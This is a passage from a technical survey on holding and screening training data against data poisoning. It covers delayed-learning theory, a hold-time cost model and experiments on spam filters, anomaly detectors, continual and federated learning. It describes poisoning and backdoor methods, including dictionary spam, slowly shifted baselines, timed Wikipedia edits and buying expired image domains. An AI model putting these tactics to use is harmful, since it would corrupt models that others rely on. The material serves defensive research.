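| Politics | 62.13% | 53.96% |
| Travel | 52.30% | 62.26% |
| College | 42.30% | 57.28% |

Accuracy collapsed in world news but rose substantially in travel and college news, where having more examples helped more than having recent ones. The overall accuracy doesn't show these differences. The figures measure the effect of a wider training window rather than a delay, because 12 months of training data still include the latest month, which a hold would remove. They still suggest that a single hold time for all subjects would be too long for some or too short for others.

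### What waiting costs

Online learning theory treats the harm from waiting as a problem of delayed feedback. A learner makes a prediction in each round and receives feedback on it only d rounds later. A quarantine has the same effect, because the model has to keep predicting while the data that would improve it are held back.

The standard measure of cost is regret, the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight:

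regret = Σ loss(learner, t) − min over fixed models Σ loss(model, t).

If each error counts as a loss of 1, a regret of 100 over 10,000 predictions means 100 more errors than the best fixed model would have made. Without delay, good algorithms keep regret to about √T over T predictions in many problems, so the average regret per prediction shrinks towards zero as T grows.

*On delayed prediction of individual sequences* (Weinberger and Ordentlich, 2002) shows that when feedback arrives d rounds late and the data can follow any sequence, the best strategy is to split the rounds among d + 1 separate learners that take turns. Each learner receives the feedback on its last prediction before its next turn, so it runs as if there were no delay. But each sees only 1/(d + 1) of the data, and their regrets add up. If one learner without delay has a regret of √T over T rounds, the total is (d + 1)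 × √(T/(d + 1)), or √((d + 1)T).

No method can do better in the worst case. If the data stay the same within each block of d + 1 rounds but change unpredictably between blocks, feedback from a block's first round arrives only after the block is over, so the learner incurs the loss from each change d + 1 times.

The cost is much lower if the data come from one unchanging distribution. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, showed that a delay then adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. Old feedback is as informative as new feedback in that case, and the learner only has to wait for it. Ignoring constants, the two bounds are about √(dT) for arbitrary data and √T + d for a fixed distribution, the forms given in *Online Learning with Local Permutations and Delayed Feedback* (2017). For 10,000 rounds, with d + 1 in place of d in the first bound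 so that it also covers no delay, they give:

| Delay in rounds | Arbitrary data | Fixed distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 332 | 110 |
| 100 | 1,005 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 3,164 | 1,100 |

Waiting therefore does little harm when nothing is changing, but a lot when the data may change at any time. This is a problem for a quarantine triggered by an alarm, which makes the model wait just when the data seem to have changed.

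When delays vary, Joulani and colleagues' bounds depend on the largest number of results outstanding at once, which corresponds to the peak backlog in a quarantine. For random delays that average 100 rounds, their formula gives an upper bound of about 180 on the expected peak over 10,000 rounds. The formula assumes that delays are independent, which can fail in a real review queue, where one alarm can hold thousands of items at once.

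*Capacity-Constrained Online Learning with Delays* (2025) shows that when all delays are equal, a learner can follow up on only a small sample of its pending results and keep the same order of regret. The size of that sample does not grow with the number of rounds. This is encouraging for operators with a small review budget, but the analogy is loose because an operator who skips a review may release poisoned data, while the learner only loses some feedback.

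#### When the best model keeps changing

Ordinary regret compares the learner with one fixed model, which is too easy a standard if the right answers drift. Wan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-stationary Delayed Online Convex Optimization*, compare the learner with a sequence of models that may change in every round. They add up the distances between successive models in that sequence to get its path length, P, which measures the total drift. Their algorithm runs several copies of gradient descent with different learning rates, because the right rate depends on how fast the target moves, and gives more weight to the copies that have done better. Its regret is at most on the order of

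√(d × T × (P + 1)),

where d is the average delay. They also prove a matching lower bound, in terms of the maximum delay, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

If the target drifts at a steady rate, P in this formula grows in proportion to T, and the regret per prediction no longer shrinks to zero but settles at a level proportional to the square root of delay times drift rate. If the target moves four times as fast, this regret doubles for a given hold, and the operator would have to cut the hold to a quarter to compensate.

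Because of the square root, the first steps of a delay do the most harm. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Csaba, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern on one image benchmark, where a delay of 10 steps caused about half the accuracy loss of a delay of 100. The theory covers only convex problems, in which any local optimum is also the best solution overall, and training a neural network is not convex.

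### How selective holding biases the training set

Joulani and colleagues assume that the length of a delay does not depend on the data. Holding all data for the same length of time satisfies this assumption, but quarantining only suspicious data violates it, because unusual data then arrive last even when they are genuine.

Suppose a new kind of legitimate transaction makes up 20% of a payment company's traffic, and its detector holds 80% of these transactions but only 5% of ordinary ones. Of every 100 transactions, 4 new ones and 76 ordinary ones go straight into training, so the new kind makes up 5% of the training data instead of 20%. Releasing the held transactions later restores the correct proportion for that period, but by then the most recent data have the same bias. A model that trains mainly on recent data will train on too few of the new transactions for as long as the detector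 treats them as unusual.

*Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) studied this bias in a simple setting, where a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and receives the rewards late. In online advertising, for example, a click is seen at once, but the absence of a click becomes clear only after the user leaves. Early results therefore make an advertisement look better than it is. If the bias runs in opposite directions for two options, the worse one can look better than the other.

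When delays are independent of the rewards, Lancewicki and colleagues' algorithm loses extra reward in proportion to the median delay, so a few very slow results do little harm. When delays depend on the rewards, the learner has to wait until the missing results are too few to reverse the ranking of the options. If the best option's average reward is 0.1 higher than the next best's, on a scale from 0 to 1, their bound on the lost reward depends on the delay within which 97.5% of results arrive. They prove that this dependence on the slowest results is largely unavoidable. This suggests that average review time is the wrong target for a quarantine, because a small group of items stuck in the queue can matter more.

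The bias becomes permanent if the operator discards suspicious data instead of releasing it. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang et al., 2025) tested a poisoning filter called EPIc, which repeatedly removes training examples that affect the model differently from the rest. EPIc removed genuine examples from the smallest group at about the same rate as poison. In one test, the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces, and the smallest group was blond men. Accuracy on the worst-served group was 40.5% with the filter and 54.8% with a version that could not remove minority examples. Overall accuracy was about 94% in both cases, so an operator who looked only at that number would have seen no harm. Across four combinations of attack and dataset, the loss for the worst-served group ranged from 3.2 to 14.3 percentage points.

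One remedy is to give more weight to the rare examples that do reach training, but this can help an attacker. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested a method that trains a first model, finds the examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model with extra copies of them. They combined it with a backdoor attack, in which poisoned examples teach the model to misclassify any input containing a certain trigger. On the face photographs, the attack succeeded 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers kept the poison out of the extra copies. It is safer to give extra weight only to rare examples that a reviewer has approved. When a balanced training set matters more than a fresh one, another safer option is to hold ordinary data for as long as unusual data.

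### A simple model of the best hold time

An illustrative model shows how the benefit and the cost of waiting combine. Its numbers do not come from any real system. Suppose people discover held poison at a constant rate r per day, so that a share e^(−rh) is still undiscovered after h days. Releasing the batch without a hold would do an expected damage of A, and each day of waiting costs c. The expected cost of a hold of h days is then

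cost(h) = A × e^(−rh) + c × h.

One more day of waiting prevents about A × r × e^(−rh) of damage. It is worthwhile as long as this is more than c, which gives the best hold time:

h = ln(Ar/c) / r.

If Ar is less than c, even the first day costs more than it saves, and the operator should release the data at once.

With A = 100, r = 0.2 and c = 1, the best hold is ln(20)/0.2, or about 15 days. By then people have discovered 95% of the poison. The expected harm is about 20, of which 15 comes from waiting. It would be 100 with no hold and about 30 with a 30-day hold.

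A is an average over clean and poisoned batches, so it depends heavily on how often alarms are genuine. Suppose poison would do 100 units of damage but only 16% of held batches contain any, as in the earlier example with a 5% false-alarm rate. A is then 16, and the best hold falls to about 6 days. Cutting false alarms to 1% raised the share of poisoned batches to 49%, which would justify a hold of about 11 days. If the operator held all incoming data and only 1% of it was poisoned, A would be 1 and the best hold would be zero.

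The effect of the discovery rate is less obvious. With A = 100 and c = 1 again:

| Poison discovered per day (r) | Best hold | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 days | 5.6 |
| 0.2 | 15 days | 20 |
| 0.05 | 32 days | 52 |
| 0.02 | 35 days | 85 |
| 0.01 | none | 100 |

As discovery slows, the best hold time gets longer, then drops to zero once waiting no longer catches enough poison to be worthwhile. Faster discovery reduces the overall harm far more than any choice of hold time can. At a discovery rate of 0.02, even the best hold prevents only 15 of the 100 units of damage.

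The least realistic assumption is that the discovery rate r is constant. Reviewers find crude poison within hours, and the rest is harder to find. A backdoor may show no sign until someone uses its trigger on a trained model, so r is close to zero if the operator only stores the data. Training a separate test model on the held data would give reviewers something to examine.

The harm from waiting is also unlikely to grow by the same amount each day. If the total harm grows with the square root of the hold's length, as the theory of drifting targets suggests, and still reaches 15 after 15 days, the best hold rises from 15 to about 19 days, because later days add less harm.

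### Continual learning as a game against an attacker

In the hold-time model, the attacker is a fixed risk. Hu and Duan instead analyse a zero-sum game in which the attacker chooses how to alter each task's data to increase the model's error, and the defender chooses how strongly to tie each update to the previous model. A strong tie keeps poison out but slows learning. They ask when the defender can guarantee that the model's error approaches the lowest possible level as the number of tasks grows.

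The answer depends on how frequent and how large the attacks are, and whether they shift the average of the data or only add noise around it. An attack counts as frequent if the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to the total number of tasks, and as infrequent if it stays below a fixed limit. The attack's size is bounded if it grows more slowly than the number of tasks.

| Frequency | Size of each attack | Shifts the average? | Can a defence guarantee convergence? |
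|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Yes | No |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | No |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | Yes, with task-to-task verification |
| Frequent | Bounded | No | Yes, with adjusted ties to the old model |

The proof of the first limit needs only a model with a single parameter. Suppose the true value is 10 and the model starts at 0. Each task supplies a noisy measurement of the true value, and the model moves part of the way towards that measurement. An attacker adds 2 to every measurement. If the model keeps moving until its starting point no longer affects the result, it ends up at 12 on average. If the starting point still has an effect, the model's average stays below 10 even without an attack. Any update rule of this kind that can learn the true value from clean data will therefore also learn the attacker's shifted value.

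In this proof the attacker poisons every task, so the proof does not show the smallest share of poisoned tasks that would defeat a defence.

Large random noise defeats the defender for a different reason. Averaging over T tasks reduces the variance of the noise by at most a factor of T, so if the variance of the attacker's noise grows in proportion to T, the error never disappears.

#### Task-to-task verification

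When attacks are rare, the defender can look for them one at a time. Hu and Duan avoid the attribution dilemma by scoring the last two updates together, with weights that cancel the effect of the model's earlier state. The score then depends only on the last two tasks and any poison in them. If it rises well above its recent average, the algorithm discards both updates.

This works much like a hold of one task, because each update stays provisional until the algorithm has compared its task with the next one. Unlike a quarantine, it lets the model use the new data in the meantime. The exact version stores about 3p² numbers for a model with p parameters, or three trillion for a model with a million. Large models therefore need an approximation, such as keeping only the diagonal of each matrix, which reduces storage to a multiple of p.

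For the convergence proof, Hu and Duan replace the recent average with a fixed formula for the threshold, chosen so that the chance of ever flagging clean tasks is at most ε. If the attacker poisons K of T tasks, the model's final error, measured as the squared distance from the true parameters, is at most on the order of

K² / (εT).

The bound holds because an attack stays below the threshold only if its size is at most about √(T/ε), and each task has a weight of about 1/T in the final model. K undetected attacks can therefore move the model by about K/√(εT), and the bound is the square of this. If an attacker poisons twice as many tasks, the defender must wait for four times as many tasks to reach the same accuracy. Reducing false alarms also lowers accuracy, because a smaller ε means a higher threshold.

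The proof assumes that the model is a linear regression, that the attacker changes only the labels, and that every direction in the data appears in a constant share of the tasks. It also assumes that the true relationship between inputs and labels never changes, which is the most important condition for a quarantine. The theorem therefore does not address how to tell a real change from an attack. A sudden real change would also raise the score, and the algorithm would discard the first data that showed it.

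The score compares neighbouring tasks, so during a lasting attack it should return to normal once both tasks contain the same shift. The method is therefore best suited to isolated bad batches. If an attack continues after the first alarm, an operator also needs a fixed set of checked data to compare against.

Hu and Duan divided two standard image collections into 100 tasks each and poisoned 10 of them at random. The score peaked at every attack, and the algorithm detected all of them. On CIFAR-100, where they trained only the last layer of a pretrained model, accuracy stayed close to that of a model that had never been attacked. Without the defence, the model learned more slowly, but its accuracy never dropped suddenly in a way that would have revealed the attacks. This supports monitoring the updates as well as test accuracy.

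#### When nearly every task contains poison

Rolling back is useless if most tasks contain poison, because the operator would discard almost everything. For bounded noise that leaves the average unchanged, Hu and Duan keep all the data and make the model less sensitive to the data. They find the directions in which a given amount of noise would do the most damage and tie the model more strongly to its previous state in those directions. For the special case where these directions stay the same over time, they prove that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/T. They also show that this bound is better than the bound for an earlier method, designed for clean data, whose error can depend on a single weak direction.

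The choice of learner also matters. Hu and Duan compared iCaRL, which replays stored examples, with EWC, which keeps the model's parameters close to their old values. With 10 poisoned tasks out of 100, iCaRL did better because the clean examples in its memory counteracted the poisoned data. It did much worse when noise was frequent.

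## Experiments on screening, holding and rolling back data

An operator can check new data before the model trains on it, or train first and undo the update if the result looks wrong. Researchers have tested both approaches, and some of the earliest experiments were on spam filters.

### Testing each email before training on it

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads, and then tried to defend it. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the scores of the words in a message that most strongly indicate either class. In their scenario, an organisation regularly retrains the filter on all the mail it receives. The attacker can only send emails, and the organisation correctly labels them as spam, which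 makes this clean-label poisoning.

The first attack fills spam emails with ordinary words, so that the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam. When these "dictionary" emails made up 1% of about 10,000 training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The emails were so long that, at 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined. A length limit would have stopped them, although Nelson and colleagues thought attackers could adapt to one.

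Their main defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures what training on an email does to the filter. For each new email, the operator takes these steps:

1. Draw 20 messages for training and 50 for testing from mail already on hand.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new email.
3. Compare how many of the 50 test messages each filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat with fresh draws, five times in all, and reject the email if it does too much harm on average.

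The small training set matters because one email among 20 has a visible effect that it would rarely have among 10,000. Every dictionary email reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average. None of 120 ordinary spam emails reduced it by more than 4.4, so any threshold between the two numbers caught every dictionary email without flagging any of the ordinary spam.

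RONI raised no false alarms on 120 emails, but with a sample that small the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5%. The emails also came from the same collection as the rest of the data, so the test does not show how RONI treats new kinds of legitimate mail. After real drift, RONI would probably reject some of that mail, because learning that an old spam phrase now appears in legitimate mail makes the filter worse at recognising the old spam.

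RONI failed against an attack aimed at a single future email. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants a customer's filter to block a competitor's bid, and so sends the customer spam that mentions the competitor's name and products. In their tests, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target email changed its classification 60% of the time. RONI measures harm on 50 test messages drawn from mail that has already arrived. The bid's distinctive words may hardly appear in those messages, so the attack emails look no worse than other spam.

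A hold might help here, although Nelson and colleagues did not test one. If the customer kept new spam out of training until the bid had arrived, the filter would train on the attack emails too late to block the bid. The customer could also add the bid to the test messages, which would expose the emails aimed at it.

They also tried keeping all the data and adjusting the filter's thresholds instead. The filter then stopped classifying legitimate mail as spam, but it classified almost all real spam as "unsure", even when attack emails made up only 1% of the mail.

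### Letting slices of time vote

An anomaly detector for network traffic learns what normal traffic looks like and flags the rest. If its training data contain an attack, it learns to treat that attack as normal. In *Casting out Demons* (2008), Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues cleaned the training data on the assumption that most attacks are brief.

The experiment used 500 hours of traffic recorded at three hosts. The researchers divided the first 300 hours into three-hour slices and trained a small detector, or micro-model, on each. All 100 micro-models voted on every packet in the next 100 hours, with more weight for those that had trained on more packets. If the share of "abnormal" votes exceeded a threshold, the packet was left out of the final detector's training set. A short attack can mislead only the few micro-models whose slices contain it, and the others outvote them. The micro-models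 vote on which packets the final detector trains on, whereas Wang and Feizi's models vote on predictions.

Cretu and colleagues tested the final detectors on the remaining 100 hours. Without cleaning, the Anagram detector missed every attack packet at all three hosts. With cleaning, it caught them all, but false alarms rose from at most 0.07% of packets to between 0.10% and 0.34%. The Payl detector improved less, catching between 61% and 87% of attack packets. These are best-case figures, because Cretu and colleagues chose the voting threshold that gave the best detection.

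Even a false-alarm rate of 0.10% produces many false alarms. The busiest host received about 775,000 packets in the test period, of which 99 belonged to attacks. At that rate, Anagram would raise about 775 false alarms there, so only about 11% of its alarms would be genuine. Cretu and colleagues proposed sending the flagged packets to a heavily monitored copy of the server, which shows whether a packet does damage. One such monitoring tool makes a server about 44 times slower, but since about one packet in a thousand would go there, they estimated that the average delay would rise by only about 4%. Automatic review of this kind is a good way to check more data with limited review capacity when harm shows up immediately, but harm from poisoned training data seldom does.

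The vote fails if an attack is prolonged. When the researchers put the same attack packet into every slice and into the data to be cleaned, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. They proposed that sites share their models of abnormal traffic, so that an attacker would have to target all the sites at once.

The vote also delays legitimate changes in traffic, for the same reason, and the voting threshold determines how long they are held. If the operator keeps replacing the oldest micro-models with new ones and all votes count equally, then with a threshold of 45%, a new kind of legitimate traffic enters the training set only when at least 55 of the 100 micro-models accept it, which takes about a week. With a threshold of 15%, near the other end of the range that worked well, it takes more than ten days.

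An operator who knows about a change in advance could shorten this wait. Cretu-Ciocarlie, Stavrou and colleagues (2009) note in *Adaptive anomaly detection via self-calibration and dynamic updating* that experts may have to give a detector recent clean data and information about expected changes to the system. They studied how fully automating this upkeep affects performance.

### Fixed filters for a learner that updates constantly

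RONI trains ten small filters for each email, and the micro-models need weeks of past traffic, so both are too slow for a learner that updates on every example. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) compared simple filters that accept or reject each example on arrival. The learner was a logistic regression, which separates two classes with a weighted sum of the inputs and adjusts the weights a little after each example.

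The simplest filter rejects examples whose values are too large overall. This defense is provably always weak. An attacker can steer the model arbitrarily close to any chosen target, and the number of poisoned examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision. Each example pushes the weights in a direction that depends on its values, and limiting their size shortens the push without changing its direction.

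A better filter measures how far an example x is from μ(y), the average of the class y that its label assigns it to. The best one in their tests, called Slab, measures this distance only along the line that joins the averages of the two classes, μ₊ and μ₋:

score = |(μ₊ − μ₋) · (x − μ(y))|.

It rejects examples with a high score. This limits the attacker in the direction that best separates the classes, while leaving clean examples free to vary in other directions.

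The experiments tested the filters on medical records, film reviews and two sets of images. Attackers who knew which filter they faced supplied 10% of the stream. Slab was the most effective filter overall. Errors were usually lowest when the filter kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples, because stricter settings removed too much of what the model needed to learn. If an operator used a filter at these settings to choose what to hold, reviewers would receive 90 to 270 clean examples and at most 100 poisoned ones from every 1,000 in the stream.

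The damage also depended on how hard the task was. Wang and colleagues construct two extreme cases in which the attacker adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones and the learner's only defense is to limit the size of examples. In the first, the input is a single number and its sign gives the answer. The model can learn the whole task from any clean example, and the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples. In the second, the input has 10,000 dimensions and each clean example carries information about only one of them. The attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples. On a hard task, clean data may repair the model too slowly to offset the poisoning.

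Slab has the same drawback as a fixed reference window. It calculates class averages from clean starting data and does not update them, so after a real change it may reject new data until a reviewer decides to recalculate the averages.

### Holding data in a delayed buffer

A filter that examines many new examples together can compare them with each other instead of with older data. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2021) used this idea in *Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams via Self-Purified Replay* to build a continual learner for image streams with many wrong labels. The learner holds new examples in a delayed buffer and keeps those that pass the filter in a purified buffer.

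1. New images and their labels go into the delayed buffer until it is full, which takes between 300 and 5,000 examples depending on the dataset.
2. A filter estimates the probability that each label is correct and moves the likely ones to the purified buffer.
3. The main network trains on the images in both buffers without using any labels, by learning to recognise two altered versions of an image as the same picture.
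4. The delayed buffer empties and starts to fill again.
5. When someone needs predictions, a copy of the network trains on the labelled examples in the purified buffer.

Only the labels have to pass the filter. Every image influences the network as soon as the buffer fills, so the design would not keep out poison hidden in the images.

The filter assumes that correctly labelled images of a class resemble each other. For each label, it measures how similar every pair of images is and calculates a score for each image v from the scores of the others:

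score(v) = (1/λ) × Σ similarity(v, u) × score(u),

where the sum covers all images u with the same label and λ is a constant. An image scores highly if it resembles other high-scoring images. The filter then splits the scores into a high group and a low group and calculates how likely each image is to belong to the high one. It repeats this on five randomly thinned versions of the network of similarities, so that a few misleading resemblances matter less.

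Kim and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing a share of the labels at random. The table compares the method's accuracy with that of the best rival method and of a version without a filter.

| Wrong labels | Best rival | No filter | With filter | Wrong labels removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30.1% | 40.1% | 43.9% | 75.5% |
| 40% | 25.5% | 31.4% | 43.0% | 70.5% |
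| 60% | 21.1% | 22.4% | 40.0% | 54.3% |

The filter made little difference at 20% noise but nearly doubled accuracy at 60%. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it raised accuracy at 60% noise from 43.0% to 84.8%.

However, random label noise is much easier to filter than an attack. With 60% of labels wrong, about 40% of the images labelled "cat" still show cats, while each of the other nine classes accounts for only about 7%, so cats remain by far the largest group, as the filter requires. An attacker would instead concentrate the errors. The closest test to this swapped labels between similar classes, such as cats and dogs. In that test, the filter added less than one percentage point on CIFAR-10, whether 20% or 40% of the labels were wrong.

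The filter did worst on the only dataset with naturally occurring label errors, 47,784 web images in 14 classes. Accuracy was 40.0% with the filter and 48.0% without it. Kim and colleagues suggest that classes such as "Spiral" and "Cinema" are too varied for their images to form clear groups. On data this varied, the filter could reduce accuracy more than the bad labels do.

#### Judging held items twice

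Waiting can also improve the filter itself, if it keeps learning while the data are on hold. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Interactive Continual Learning via Real-time Noisy Human Feedback*, use this in a system that trains a language model, LLaMA-7B, on corrections from users. A separate model, the purifier, calculates a margin for each example:

margin = score of the given label − highest score of any other label.

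An example counts as clean if its margin is zero or more, and as noisy if its margin is negative. When the buffer is full, a newer version of the purifier recalculates the margins. Examples that get the same result both times go into a clean store or a noisy store, and the system discards the rest. It trains on the noisy store without using the labels.

The tests used two datasets, TACRED and FewRel, in which the model has to identify the relation between two things named in a sentence. Yang and colleagues simulated the users by replacing 20% of the correct labels at random. On TACRED, average accuracy at the end of training was 82.7%, compared with 74.3% for the best competing method. On FewRel, it was 84.8%, compared with 81.9%. With half the labels wrong, the system still reached 74.0% on TACRED.

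The purifier explains only a small part of this lead. Removing it lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on TACRED and 1.7 on FewRel, although the model also forgot more of its earlier tasks. These comparisons removed the whole purifier, so they do not show whether the second judgement is better than the first alone.

The rule for discarding examples is also risky after a real change. An example that reflects the change may look wrong at first and right once the purifier has learned more, and the system then discards it because its status changed. It would be safer to send such examples to a reviewer, since waiting has produced new information about them. Yang and colleagues warn that their purifier suits random noise and may not cope with biased feedback or deliberate attacks.

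### Training first and rolling back

Some harm becomes visible only after training. Pawlak and colleagues propose saving the model before each new task, training on the task, and then testing whether it was poisoned. If the test is positive, the operator restores the saved model and skips the task.

An accuracy check can miss poisoned data, because the operator usually has to set aside part of the new data as the test set. If an attacker has blurred all the images in a task, the test images are blurred too, and the model does reasonably well on them. Pawlak and colleagues instead measure how much training changed the model. They run the task's images through the old and new versions, compare the average activity in each layer, and keep a running total of the differences from the first layer to the last. If the running total rises more steeply than a threshold, they treat the task as poisoned.

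The threshold is set by training several times on one clean task near the start, each time from a different random starting point, and recording how steeply the total rises. The operator has to be sure this task is clean, and later tasks have to resemble it in size and kind.

They tested the method on tasks made from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Each task had ten classes, and the attack blurred the images in either all or half of them. Blurring only half the classes was harder to detect:

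| Threshold, from the runs on the clean task | Detected, all classes blurred | Detected, half blurred | Clean tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value | 80% | 60% | 2.2% |
| 90th percentile | 85% | 70% | 2.2% |
| 75th percentile | 95% | 80% | 20% |

The false-alarm figures are encouraging because every clean task introduced ten classes at once, which is a kind of legitimate distribution shift. But the test was small. The scores are consistent with 45 clean and 20 poisoned tasks, not with the 8% poisoned share the paper states, so the 2.2% false-alarm rate corresponds to one false alarm.

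The threshold matters a great deal if attacks are rare. Suppose an attacker has poisoned 1% of tasks by blurring half the classes. About 24% of alarms would be genuine with the 90th percentile as the threshold, but only about 4% with the 75th. Each false alarm makes the model skip a clean task, so it never learns that task's ten classes.

Pawlak and colleagues report how often the test was right, but not how accurate the model was after a rollback. The benefit of a rollback also depends on the learner. Storing clean examples helped, as it did in Hu and Duan's tests. Methods that stored 2,000 of them lost accuracy on the poisoned task but not on past or future tasks.

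### Small leaks over many updates

A filter that catches most of the poison in one batch may still fail over thousands of updates. *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) calls this "backdoor leakage". The paper studies federated learning, in which many users' devices train a shared model on their own data and send only the resulting updates to a central server. The attackers controlled some of the devices and tried to plant a backdoor.

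In 12,000 rounds of training on images of handwritten characters, attackers who controlled only 3% of devices eventually made the backdoor work almost every time against every existing defence tested. Each defence let a little poison through in each round, and the effect accumulated. A filter that misses 10% of the poison lets in as much during 12,000 rounds as would get in during 1,200 rounds with no filter.

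One defence trains two models. The first learns from all the data and stays up to date. The second starts from scratch whenever the data change noticeably, learns only from filtered data, and stops training early, before it learns the backdoor. If the first model gives the answer that the attacker is suspected of promoting, the system uses the second model's answer. With attackers controlling 15% of devices, the backdoor worked 0.7% of the time, compared with at least 98% for the existing defences.

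This experiment is also useful because it combines a benign shift with an attack. In one test, the researchers removed 90% of the examples of four classes partway through training. The two-model system still classified 99.7% of clean images correctly, and the backdoor worked about 1% of the time. However, the shift was virtual drift, and real drift would have been a harder test.

The result means that a quarantine is not enough, even if it misses little poison in each batch. The operator should also retrain the model from scratch on checked data from time to time, so that the missed poison does not keep building up.

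### Delaying the collection of web data

Operators who train on web data often use datasets that other people collect. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined two weaknesses in how such datasets are collected, both directly relevant to a quarantine.

Wikipedia regularly publishes snapshots of its articles, which developers use for training. Volunteers undo vandalism within minutes on average, so a bad edit made at a random time is unlikely to be in a snapshot. But the snapshot process visited articles in a predictable order, and an attacker could work out to the minute when it would reach a given article. An edit made just before then would stay in the snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer soon undid it on the live site.

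Carlini and colleagues propose two remedies. The site can visit articles in random order, or it can delay adding new content to the snapshot and apply any corrections trusted moderators make in the meantime.

Delaying the snapshot protects it better than randomising the order in which articles are visited. Suppose moderators undo a bad edit after ten minutes, and a snapshot takes a day to visit every article in random order. A bad edit made during that day then has about a 0.7% chance of being in the snapshot. The random order is a large improvement, but an attacker who edits many articles will still get some edits in. If the site instead waits a day before finalising each article, a bad edit gets in only if moderators miss it for the whole day. The dataset's users don't have to do any extra review, because the moderators already check edits. But according to the NSA guidance, reviewers can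 miss subtle edits.

The second weakness affects image datasets that consist of links and captions. Developers download the images from those links, sometimes years later, when some of the web domains have expired and are for sale. Anyone who buys a domain can replace its images. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets, and that $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in any of the ten they studied, depending on the dataset.

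A quarantine that stores only links would have the same problem, because the model could train on a different image from the one a reviewer approved. The operator should store the content itself, or at least a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the content does. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets adopted hash checks. But these checks also fail after a harmless change, such as resizing an image.

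### Crude poison and the missing tests

The defences in these experiments worked best against poison that did broad damage, appeared briefly or consisted of random errors. An operator who mainly fears vandalism, faulty sensors or careless labelling can therefore expect automatic screening to work well. The defences were much weaker against attackers who had a narrow target or enough patience, even when the attack wasn't designed to pass a particular filter.

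The experiments provide less evidence about the review that is supposed to follow an alarm. In the tests of filters and rollback, software made every decision, and usually the only choices were to train on the data or discard them. Nobody measured how many wrongly rejected examples a person could have recovered, or how long that would have taken. The buffers of Kim and Yang released data once full, so their hold times depended on how fast data arrived rather than on how long an investigation would take.

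A more informative experiment would use one data stream containing a genuine shift and an attack that trigger the same alarm. Researchers could vary how long they hold data and how many items people review, and measure the model's accuracy throughout. The genuine shift should change some of the correct answers, because RONI, the micro-models and Slab are most likely to reject data the model needs when that happens.

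## Experiments with attackers who adapt to the defence

An attacker who expects a detector can introduce poison slowly, make it resemble clean data, or use too little to affect any average. Researchers have tested all three tactics, usually against a detector or filter on its own rather than a whole quarantine.

### Moving the baseline slowly

A detector that keeps retraining on recent data can learn to accept an attack. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues demonstrated this in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), using traffic from Abilene, an American research network with 12 sites. Their detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that explain most of the variation in a dataset, and flagged traffic that those patterns could not explain. The attacker controlled one site and planned a denial-of-service attack, which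 floods a target with traffic. In the week before, the attacker sent extra traffic of widely varying volume along the same route. Retraining made this variation part of the main patterns, so the detector treated it as normal.

When trained on clean data, the detector missed 4% of attacks. Adding an average of 4% to the traffic on the poisoned links doubled that rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. A slower version, called "Boiling Frog", raised traffic by about 5% a week for three weeks and gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection. If the increases compounded, traffic ended about 16% above its starting level. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* reports that the slower attack needs much less extra traffic but takes moderately longer.

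Holding new data for one week would only have delayed the slow version of the attack, but with a fixed reference window the detector would have measured a 16% rise instead of a 5% one.

Letting PCA keep more patterns did not help. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) instead proposed a robust form of PCA that gives a minority of extreme values much less influence on the patterns. Under attack, it balanced missed attacks and false alarms better than the original detector.

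#### More resistance in industrial control

Later tests on neural networks showed that gradual poisoning can be much harder to carry out. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) studied anomaly detectors for industrial plants. The detector was an autoencoder, a network that compresses sensor readings and reconstructs them. It raised an alarm when the reconstruction error stayed above a threshold, and it retrained only on data that had raised no alarm.

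The attacker knew everything about the detector and could falsify one sensor's readings. The attacker wanted the detector to later accept a dangerous false reading, such as a low water level for a full tank, which would make the tank overflow. The poisoned data also had to avoid raising an alarm.

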